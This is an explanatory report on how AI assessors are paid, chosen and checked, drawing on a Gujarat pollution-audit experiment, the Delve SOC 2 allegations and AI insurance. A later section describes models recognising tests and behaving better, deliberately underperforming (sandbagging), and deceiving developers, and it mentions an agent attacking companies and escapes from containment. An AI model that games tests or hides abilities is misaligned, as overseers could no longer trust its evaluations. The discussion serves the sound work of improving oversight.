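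The system had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that would have cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile factory, and some auditors probably took no measurements.

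The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A randomly chosen half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of $900 per audit in the first year.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
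- In the second year they paid for accuracy, with $1,050 per audit for the most accurate half of auditors and $700 for the least accurate quarter.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors under that system had reported 7% of plants over the limit for particles in boiler smoke and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 56% of the re-checked readings were within legal limits, compared with almost 85% of the auditors' readings.

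Under the new system, this gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. False reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of smoke readings just below the limit, compared with the 14% that the colleges found.

Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the change. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a plant that had not hired it than at one that had.

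About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also emitting less pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. For one common measure of dirty water, a fall of 0.30 would be about 60 milligrams per litre, an amount equal to twice the legal limit. The average depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% reduces the overall effect from 0.21 to 0.11, although other measurements at the same plants suggest that the extreme readings were genuine.

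Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half. An honest report therefore put a very dirty plant at far greater risk of these penalties than a slightly dirty one.

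Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They could not tell how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but this comparison was not randomised. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because a central fund would achieve little if plants could still choose their auditor, and auditors who faced no re-checks could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately. The two-year experiment also does not show whether the colleges would eventually have begun colluding with the auditors.

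### How far the experiment applies to AI

A smoke reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second laboratory can repeat it within days. Some AI tests can also be repeated. If a developer preserves a version of its model, a second assessor can measure again how often that version breaks into a test computer. A judgement that a company's safety staff have too little influence is much harder to re-check. For judgements like this, accuracy bonuses could even do harm by rewarding assessors for agreeing with whoever does the re-check.

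Random assignment also needs auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms with the same basic skills, but a specialist in biological weapons cannot do the work of a specialist in deception. A regulator might still choose at random among two or three qualified groups for each kind of test. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors have to spend heavily to learn a client's business, as AI assessors do.

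Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented numbers. The compromises AI assessors have disclosed are much milder, such as leaving out a criticism they could not fully support, so a similar reform of AI auditing would have less dishonesty to remove. It might also change developers' behaviour less, because Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, while the White House accord is voluntary and, in President Trump's words, "morally binding".

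### An assessor that refuses the fee

METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives. It did not charge OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face breach, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that it assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. In DeAngelo's inequality, METR's future profit from each developer is zero.

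Even unpaid assessors have a reason to protect their future access. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report, though they stood by its findings. So they felt some of the pressure that a fee would create. Three-quarters of METR's recent assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI were at Anthropic, so it also depends heavily on that one developer for access.

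Personal ties also raise doubts about assessors' independence. NPR reported that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff and has disclosed that people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has since adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably crossed paths with people at the companies. A ban on all such ties would therefore exclude many of the people best able to find faults.

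Other assessors do take developers' money. Vals AI charges developers for its tests, and Brundage and colleagues describe the field as funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. A developer can withhold payment from a paid assessor as well as access. But a paid assessor can hire more people when demand rises, while METR has to find another donor.

### Accenture's two jobs at Anthropic

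The largest paid arrangement so far is the work that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will do inside Anthropic, which will pay Accenture directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026).

A cap on the share of an assessor's revenue that comes from one client would not rule out Accenture's work for Anthropic. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the two companies have also had a joint business group since December 2025 that promotes Anthropic's products to large organisations, so a harsh report on Claude could cost Accenture sales. If Accenture made $20 million in profit from the evaluation work and another $100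 million from the joint business, it would have $120 million to lose by offending Anthropic.

Financial auditors have the same problem. Lee and Crenshaw observe that consulting, tax and other services bring in close to two-thirds of the revenue of the four largest accounting firms. US rules therefore bar auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but no such rule exists for AI.

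The researchers' open letter on embedded assessors, published on the day of the announcement, would rule out the arrangement because a partnership to sell Claude is clearly significant other business. The letter allows fees that don't depend on the findings, so METR's policy is stricter than the letter requires. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed the letter. When NPR asked Accenture about the conflict of interest, the company referred to press releases that did not mention it.

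Anthropic says it is paying directly because the work is important and urgent and nobody has yet settled how to fund it. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic wants the money to come from "pooled or government sources" in the long run. This is a reasonable defence of the payment, since no such pool exists and METR is small, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose a business partner. Anthropic's announcement cites Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI in practice, which is relevant, though Accenture gained it partly by selling AI.

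The terms of publication could make the conflict worse. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators new to working with it. If that applies to Faculty, Anthropic will choose the assessor, pay it and approve what it publishes. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were "critical".

However, the deal is not exclusive. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in more evaluators under different funding arrangements. Those evaluators could do something like Gujarat's re-checks. If METR used its own money to repeat a random fifth of Faculty's tests and published the differences, readers could see whether the paid assessor was more lenient.

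### Other ways to pay

Every alternative to having the developer pay the assessor removes some of the developer's influence but gives someone else a chance to *capture* the assessor, meaning to influence its work to serve their interests.

| Arrangement | Who would probably choose the assessor | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers, pooled by an industry body | The body's board | The developers that contribute most |
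| Assignment by a regulator | Officials | Politicians, or developers that might later employ the officials |
| Philanthropy | The assessor chooses its subjects, if developers agree | Large donors, and developers through access |
| Payment by customers | The largest customers | Customers that also invest in the developer or resell its models |

Even a small *pooled levy* could raise a lot of money. A 0.1% charge on $50 billion of AI revenue would raise $50 million a year, about twice METR's estimated budget. But if each developer could still choose its own assessor and have the pool pay, it could keep looking for a lenient one. If an industry board chose instead, it might avoid assessors who had embarrassed its members, or limit all assessors to narrow questions.

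*Assignment by a regulator* comes closest to the Gujarat system. It takes away a developer's power to dismiss its assessor, which neither a levy nor philanthropy does by itself. But it works only if the regulator wants honest findings, and a government that depends on AI companies for economic growth may not. Trump recently praised the industry's executives for their "tremendous self-policing", CNBC reported. Random selection from a published list would make it harder for officials to favour lenient assessors, but they could still decide who is on the list.

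Philanthropic funding can arrive quickly, as METR's fundraising in 2026 shows. Donors' interests could bias findings in either direction, since a donor who owns shares in a developer gains from reassuring reports, while one who fears AI may prefer to fund alarming ones. An assessor could follow the accountants' limits and take no more than 10 or 15% of its income from any one donor, though few small nonprofits could afford to.

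*Payment by customers* has some support from evidence on credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, both rating the same companies. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Customers who pay for AI assessments would also want to know about faults, but mainly those that affect them, and each would prefer that another customer paid. The largest customers may not be neutral. Amazon, for example, sells access to Claude through its cloud service and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

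Brundage and colleagues think having insurers pay assessors also deserves attention, because an insurer loses money when an assessment is too lenient. They recommend research before anyone settles on a payment model, since there is little evidence about how the alternatives perform.

Another kind of remedy is for governments to license assessors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, assessors who depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". But AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under the leading licensing proposals, including the model that Fathom promotes and the federal FRONTIER Act, developers would typically still select and pay their verifiers. Assessors caught hiding a fault would face the added penalty of losing their licence, but they would have just as much financial reason to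 keep the client. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates, yet under the old system they wrongly reported almost three in ten readings as legal.

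## How anyone can tell a good assessment from a bad one

The engineering colleges in Gujarat could expose a false smoke reading by repeating the measurement. Most buyers of an AI audit have nobody to repeat the work, so they judge it by its price and the auditor's name.

Suppose a software company needs a clean audit report to win a contract worth $100,000 in profit. A careful audit costs $20,000 and a superficial one costs $5,000. The superficial audit saves $15,000, so the company will prefer it unless there is more than a 15% chance that the customer will notice and walk away. Careful auditors then lose clients. George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used car market in 1970. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Careful auditors, unlike those owners, can stay in the market by cutting their hours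 to match the lower price, and customers may never notice.

Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". An impressive LinkedIn profile may belong to someone who has never done an assessment. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which builds evaluation tools, says she has to work out with every client what a good result would be. This can produce a better test for that client, but it makes two firms' results very hard to compare.

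### How much did the assessor check?

One remedy is to label each audit by how much checking went into it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that would do this, though their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | One system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
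| 2 (moderate) | Months | One or more systems, test logs, past incidents, staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Any system or decision, with full access to models and constant monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
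| 4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this plus the hardware, with surprise inspections by separate teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

A Level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At Level 2, the auditor would also repeat some of the developer's tests and check whether managers had followed the rules for releasing the model. These checks should expose a developer that published only its best results, but they could still miss a secret training run.

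The higher levels are also meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a developer's public chatbot is well controlled, but the developer's engineers might be using a more capable model with fewer safeguards, or the developer might loosen a filter a week after the audit.

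Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first Level 1 audits. They also cite the outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss as a promising early example, but don't assign it a level. They acknowledge that some other industries would not call Level 1 an audit. In January 2026 they expected Level 2 to become possible by the middle of the year. METR's current work at Anthropic seems close to Level 2, since it covers incidents and company practices as well as models. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for Level 2, but OpenAI's control over interviews is a serious limitation.

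The main obstacle to Levels 3 and 4 is that an auditor can't be sure it has seen everything. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safeguard with a small change to the code. To rule out a secret training run, the auditor would need a reliable account of how the company used all its computing power. The cryptographic tools for this are still immature, and constantly monitoring a developer's most sensitive systems creates new opportunities for leaks. Brundage and colleagues thought Level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and Level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Level 3 would also require someone other than the developer to pay, a condition METR already meets.

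The labels would help buyers only if someone checked them. Otherwise a careless firm could describe three weeks of work as Level 2 and charge less than an honest competitor.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

To certify the regional bank against ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, an auditor would first read its AI policies and then visit to see whether staff follow them. The auditor would check, for example, whether the bank has assessed how its chatbot could harm customers and who decides whether to switch it off. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, and the bank can leave some out if it justifies this in writing. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

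The standard sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum number of leaks. Even if the bank's own tests found twelve leaks in 5,000 messages, it could still get the certificate, as long as it had recorded the leaks, assessed the risk and followed its own procedure for accepting them. The certifier would not normally send the chatbot hostile messages itself. The bank also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a customer should check that the chatbot is included.

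The certificate is still useful, because a bank that doesn't know which AI systems it uses can't test them.

### Certifying people, methods or firms

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to help buyers choose an assessor.

*Certifying individuals* would show that an auditor has the right knowledge and skills. The government's example is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for people working in computer security. But a certificate in AI assurance would need to be based on good courses, and the government found no clear route into AI auditing. The government also has to decide how to distinguish the new profession from existing ones such as data science.

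*Certifying processes* would show that a firm uses a sound method for a particular job, such as checking a system for bias. Buyers would know what to expect from each supplier. But assessors often combine several methods for one client, and a certified method is hard to update. The government also worried that certificates would lead people to think there is agreement on best practice when there isn't.

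*Accrediting firms* would extend what UKAS already does for companies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. But few comparable standards exist for other kinds of AI assurance, and assurance firms do such different work that one set of requirements is unlikely to fit them all.

The government began with individuals because it thought the market too immature for the other two. This seems sensible, since a well-trained auditor can learn a new method when a certificate for the old one loses its value. The government still thought it was too early for a professional register, and it asked a consortium to spend the first year preparing a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assessors need from clients. Certification could follow, perhaps starting with auditors.

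A year later, techUK's *One year on* reported that all three were still in progress. The consortium, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, had not agreed on a skills framework, and the field had no professional body of its own to enforce standards. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to develop better ways to measure AI systems. The government had promised to open its £11 million innovation fund in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still planning to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". A British bank therefore has little more help in choosing an AI auditor than it had when the roadmap appeared.

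### SOC 2 and the falling price of a report

American accountants have had versions of all three safeguards for years, but their experience with SOC 2 reports suggests that these may not be enough. In a SOC 2 report, a certified public accountant gives an opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. The accountant needs a licence and must follow written standards, and other accountants review the accounting firm's work. Software companies often need one of these reports before a large customer will sign a contract.

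Dozens of vendors now sell software that speeds up SOC audits. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, clients once had to send the auditor dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets, and the software saves work by collecting much of this evidence automatically. But some vendors promise results in weeks or even hours, and these vendors dominate online search results. Most of them can't sign a report because they aren't CPA firms, so they send clients to networks of accountants, often small firms, that can.

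A vendor that brings clients to an auditor has power over that auditor. If a small firm gets 200 of its 250 clients through one vendor, one awkward finding could put all 200 at risk. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* reports that some vendors sell the audit as part of a package and set the auditor's fee. Contracts may also impose a deadline or make the auditor pay for access to evidence. Such terms can breach the ethics code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

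Accountants who do slower work say they are under intense pressure to cut fees. Terry O'Brien of Schellman describes template reports, any five of which are "exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with the firms that produce these reports, so it has an interest in criticizing them. The vendors reply, correctly, that they have made SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible.

### The allegations against Delve

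Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI to get companies through such audits in days. It raised $32 million in July 2025. In March 2026 an anonymous author, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company had faked much of the work. DeepDelver claimed to work for one of several hundred clients that had received an email about a leak of Delve's audit reports.

The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence, and that audit firms then signed them. DeepDelver also alleges that the software supplied minutes of board meetings that never happened, and that clients could publish a page listing their security measures before they had done any work. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that reports allegedly described some controls as effective when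 evidence was missing.

DeepDelver's account of the sale illustrates price competition. Delve first asked for $15,000, then $13,000. When the client mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for the audits. The client signed anyway, partly because well-known companies used Delve. The client later adopted security policies that it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. DeepDelver presents clients as victims, but this client had also found it convenient not to look closely.

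Delve denies the allegations. It says it doesn't issue audit reports, that independent auditors are responsible for their opinions, and that the evidence it was accused of faking consisted of standard templates. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, stolen company data and mixed it with invented claims to smear Delve. He also apologised to customers and wrote that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered customers free new audits and halted all automation involving audit work.

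Both sides therefore agree that internal data got out and that Delve supplied templates for board meetings and risk assessments. Delve's decision to halt the automation implies its software was involved in audits, but not that it wrote the conclusions. Development Corporate reports that one audit firm has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients announced they were moving to rivals. Delve also parted ways with its early backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator. These decisions show a loss of confidence but don't prove fraud. In May, the law firm Jackson Lewis, writing in Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, still described the matter as disputed and unfolding.

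The AICPA responded to the wider problem that month with guidance for peer reviewers. Accounting firms in its programme have a peer review only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that looking at one SOC 2 engagement is often not enough, because a template can look reasonable until the reviewer sees it again. If a firm's deadlines look unrealistic, reviewers may now compare about five engagements. If the risk assessments and tests are identical, reviewers should usually conclude that the work broke professional standards.

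Checking five files is enough to expose a firm that copies nearly everything, but it is much less likely to catch occasional carelessness. If one in ten of a firm's audits is bad, a reviewer who picks five at random has a 59% chance of seeing only good ones.

Accountants are now extending this system to AI. The AICPA has announced a service that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

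### What a careful assessor can still miss

A SOC 2 auditor can check whether a company removes former employees' accounts by comparing a list of leavers with a list of users. For many questions about AI, even an honest and well-trained assessor has no method as reliable as this.

Tests are often too short and soon out of date. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had only six days on site. Brundage and colleagues found that most assessments of frontier models covered a single point in time, and that developers often updated their systems without giving assessors access to check the new version. They want each conclusion to lapse when the conditions it was based on change. If a model were updated after a March report, a bank using it in June would then know that the report no longer applied.

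Models may also *recognise a test* and behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it recognises nine out of ten test scenarios, the assessor will measure a rate of 1%. Running more of the same tests would make that figure more precise without correcting the error. The incidents of 2026 suggest that what a model believes about its situation can greatly affect its behaviour. Google said that Gemini stopped attacking three companies once it recognised that they were real, so its behaviour in a simulation would have been a poor guide to its behaviour outside one.

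Even without such recognition, results may not carry over to real use. A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and *ecological validity* if its conditions resemble real ones. One of Chowdhury's clients worried that an AI assistant in a car might distract the driver. General-knowledge scores would have been almost useless for judging this risk, and no existing test measured it, so her firm had to design one.

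AI agents are especially hard to assess because they take many steps and can encounter a very wide range of situations. Brown says that an outside auditor can often test only individual parts and then judge whether the whole system is probably safe. But a system can be dangerous even if each part seems safe when tested alone. For example, a model that refuses to write a complete hacking program might still write ten harmless-looking pieces for an agent that assembles them.

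The test environment may also differ from what the assessor thinks it is, as Irregular's did. An accreditor checking Irregular's policies and its staff's qualifications could easily have missed the open internet connection.

### Inspecting the assessors

The White House accord requires outside assessments but doesn't define who may conduct them or what counts as independence. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour, as Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, warns. Her firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

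Brundage and colleagues want a permanent body to inspect AI auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The PCAOB sets standards for the auditors of companies listed in the US, inspects their work and can punish them. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could pay its staff more than a government agency, though a government would approve its standards. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

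Such an inspector, unlike a bank, could read an assessor's confidential working papers, compare reports on different developers and ask a second assessor to repeat an audit with the same access. If repeating an audit costs as much as the original, checking one in five would add 20% to the total bill. A bank would then not have to judge each report itself, because assessors would have reason to fear the consequences of bad work. Many of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they are proposing scrutiny of their own field, but an official inspector would also make that field's reports easier to sell.

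The PCAOB's recent history is less encouraging. According to Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026), American enforcement against auditors has stalled and investors have turned to the courts. In March, Deloitte agreed to finalise a $34 million settlement over its audits of an abandoned nuclear project. Journal of Accountancy reported that some members of Congress also tried to merge the PCAOB into the Securities and Exchange Commission, but a Senate official ruled that the proposal could not go into a budget bill. An AI inspector could face similar political pressure. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint its board, with many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

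A more fundamental objection is that early standards could keep immature methods in use. A rule written when most people used AI as a chatbot might require an assessor to send a model 1,000 dangerous questions. Two years later the main risk might be AI agents breaking into computers, but assessors would still spend their budgets on the questions because an inspector would ask for the results. Developers would also train their models to do well on that test. The UK government had a similar concern about certifying processes.

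Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals and let assessors choose their methods. Chowdhury also favours standards that specify what an evaluation must achieve rather than the exact test to use. But vague goals make it easier for a developer to shop for a lenient assessor, and for that assessor to defend weak work as a matter of judgement.

An inspector could begin by checking whether the assessor ran the tests it described, wrote its conclusions after seeing the evidence, and disclosed its business with the developer. These checks would address the kind of misconduct alleged at Delve, and they don't depend on the unsettled question of how best to test an AI agent. Rules on test methods could wait until different assessors, given the same model and access, regularly reach similar results.

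## Insurers as buyers of AI assessments

An insurer can lose money by relying on a careless audit. If it covers a regional bank's chatbot and the chatbot leaks customers' balances, the insurer pays the claims, even if the audit report was reassuring. It also sees many audits and claims, so it can learn which auditors to trust.

### How an audit changes the price of cover

Suppose the bank wants $10 million of cover for a year. The insurer believes that half of such chatbots are well controlled, with a 1% chance of causing a $10 million loss, and half are badly controlled, with a 7% chance. Knowing nothing else, it estimates the bank's chance of a loss at 4%, which makes the expected loss $400,000. It adds 25% for costs and profit and asks for a premium of $500,000.

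Now suppose an audit can tell the two kinds of chatbot apart nine times out of ten. If the bank's chatbot passes, the chance of a loss becomes:

*0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 7% = 1.6%*

The premium falls to $200,000 if the chatbot passes the audit. If it fails, the chance of a loss is 6.4% and the premium rises to $800,000. A bank that is confident in its chatbot would pay $50,000 for this audit, and a bank whose chatbot fails has a strong reason to fix the faults and try again.

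A superficial audit that is right only six times out of ten would lower the chance to 3.4% and the premium to $425,000. An insurer that mistook it for the careful one would charge $200,000 for cover with expected claims of $340,000 a year. The insurer therefore has a reason to check the auditor's work, unlike a customer who only wants to see a certificate.

Once the bank has cover, it has less to lose from a leak and may become careless, a problem called *moral hazard*. The insurer can respond by making the bank pay the first part of any loss, or by requiring new tests when the model changes.

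Insurers have helped build testing systems before. According to AI Frontiers, the American product certifier Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned buildings down.

### AIUC-1 and other cover on sale

The closest AI equivalent is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that insures AI agents for up to $50 million per customer. It requires customers to be certified under its own standard, AIUC-1, which covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact.

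According to Schellman (2026), the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, AIUC runs thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and issues the certificate, while Schellman gathers the audit evidence. The agent is retested every quarter. Sensiba (2026), another audit firm, says that auditors review the agent's code, settings and logs. A bank could get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without anyone attacking its chatbot, but AIUC's certificate requires such attacks. A model that changed just after a quarterly test could still run for almost three months before the next one.

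The voice company ElevenLabs is a named policyholder. Fieldguide, which makes software for audit firms, announced its AIUC-1 certificate in May (Fieldguide, 2026), and the finance software company BlackLine followed in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). KPMG obtained one for an agent that interviews KPMG staff to collect their expertise. The agent went through more than 900 technical tests, fewer than the thousands of scenarios AIUC advertises, though tests and scenarios may be counted differently. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certificate "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

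On 19 October 2026, the AICPA announced its joint service with AIUC, which adds a SOC 2 report to AIUC's testing of the AI agent. Journal of Accountancy reports that the service is still in a pilot and should launch fully in early 2027. The SOC 2 part could suffer from the same price-cutting and template reports as other SOC 2 work, but AIUC's test attacks on the agent would be harder to copy from one client to the next.

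*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes other sellers that assess their customers differently. Munich Re, a large German insurer, agrees on a target accuracy with the customer and pays if the system falls below it. Munich Re itself evaluated one such system, a mortgage-screening tool. Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI, which costs less but relies on honest answers. Armilla, backed by two syndicates in the Lloyd's of London market, covers up to $25 million of losses from problems such as poor performance and invented answers.

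### Insurers that leave AI out

Larger insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from corporate policies. In November 2025, PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* cited a *Financial Times* report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to do so. Berkley's wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a borrower sued a bank and wrongly alleged that its chatbot had misled her, the bank could lose its cover for the whole claim.

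By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, CSIS reports. Insurers won't necessarily use the exclusions, and AIG says it has no current plans to. The insurer Mosaic explained the industry's caution by calling AI too much of a "black box", according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

Exclusions could eventually increase demand for assessments. A bank whose ordinary policy no longer covers its chatbot may buy a specialist policy and accept the tests that come with it. For now, many older policies cover AI without mentioning it. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others, including researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that such coverage made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. An insurer that hasn't priced a risk is unlikely to commission an audit of it. In cyber insurance,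 exclusions were similarly followed by specialist policies, and the market took about 20 years to mature.

### A proposal to make developers buy insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants the law to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. He proposes this in AI Frontiers as an alternative to licensed assessors whom developers choose and pay. The government would set a minimum amount of coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. Each insurer would decide how to assess the developer, might hire a specialist firm to do it, and could insist on safety improvements.

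The developer would still choose its insurer and could look for a lenient one. But a lenient insurer would have to pay for its mistakes, which Weil sees as the main advantage over an assessor who only collects a fee. Policies would typically last a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment.

Weil wants to make insurance compulsory because a developer can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would remove the risk. The precaution would prevent $100 million of expected harm, but the developer expects to lose only $20 million without it, so it wouldn't spend the $50 million. If the law required $6 billion of coverage, expected claims alone would add $60 million to the premium, and the developer would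 save money by taking the precaution.

With $300 million of cover, roughly the reported limit of OpenAI's cover for new AI risks, expected claims would add only $3 million, too little to change the decision. The plan therefore needs far more insurance than the market has so far offered. It also needs courts that hold developers liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer that expects no successful claims has little reason to look for faults.

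### Prices without a history of losses

Insurers usually base prices on past claims, but few exist for AI, and their sizes vary enormously. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a customer false information, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk lacks a loss history and that insurers can learn about AI by attacking live systems, which is quite cheap. Trout works at AIUC but did the underlying research before joining. Nuclear insurers had very little data in the 1970s, yet they estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report had estimated one for every 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate proved to be the right order of magnitude.

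An estimate of that quality can show that a danger deserves attention but still be too rough to price a policy. If the bank's true chance of a loss were 5% instead of 1.6%, its insurer would collect $200,000 and expect to pay $500,000. AI systems also change quickly, which Trout accepts is a more serious problem than missing data. Trout wants insurers to keep testing throughout the policy, and argues that even crude premiums based on company size would discourage companies from expanding recklessly. But careful and careless companies of the same size would then pay the same premium, so neither would have a reason to buy an audit.

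Insurers of frontier developers face the same access problem as other assessors. In June 2026 the broker Gallagher Re concluded that restricted releases and outdated public tests left insurers unable to evaluate the most capable models. Insurers have some bargaining power, however, because they can charge more when a developer won't show them the evidence. If insurance were compulsory, the developer couldn't avoid the higher premium by going uninsured.

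### One fault, a thousand claims

If the insurer covered 1,000 banks whose chatbots had all passed the careful audit, it would collect $200 million a year and expect 16 claims totalling $160 million. But if all the banks rented the same model and a single fault in it caused a loss at every one, the claims would come to $10 billion, or 50 years of premiums. Auditing each bank wouldn't remove this risk, so the insurer would need an assessment of the developer as well.

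Weil limits the plan to losses that private insurers can pay. Beyond that point, the insurer would go bankrupt too and would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil suggests that all frontier developers share the cost of a larger disaster caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do, with government support for the most extreme losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes *catastrophe bonds*, in which investors put up money that they can lose if a defined disaster occurs, in return for regular payments from a developer. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power it uses.

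Weil adds that precautions against ordinary losses also make catastrophes less likely. This argument is plausible for a breach like the one at Hugging Face, because better containment would help against both small and large escapes. It is less convincing for models that deceive their developers. Deception may produce no claims for years, so an insurer that renews its policies annually might never pay for work like Apollo's.

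### Does insurance make companies safer?

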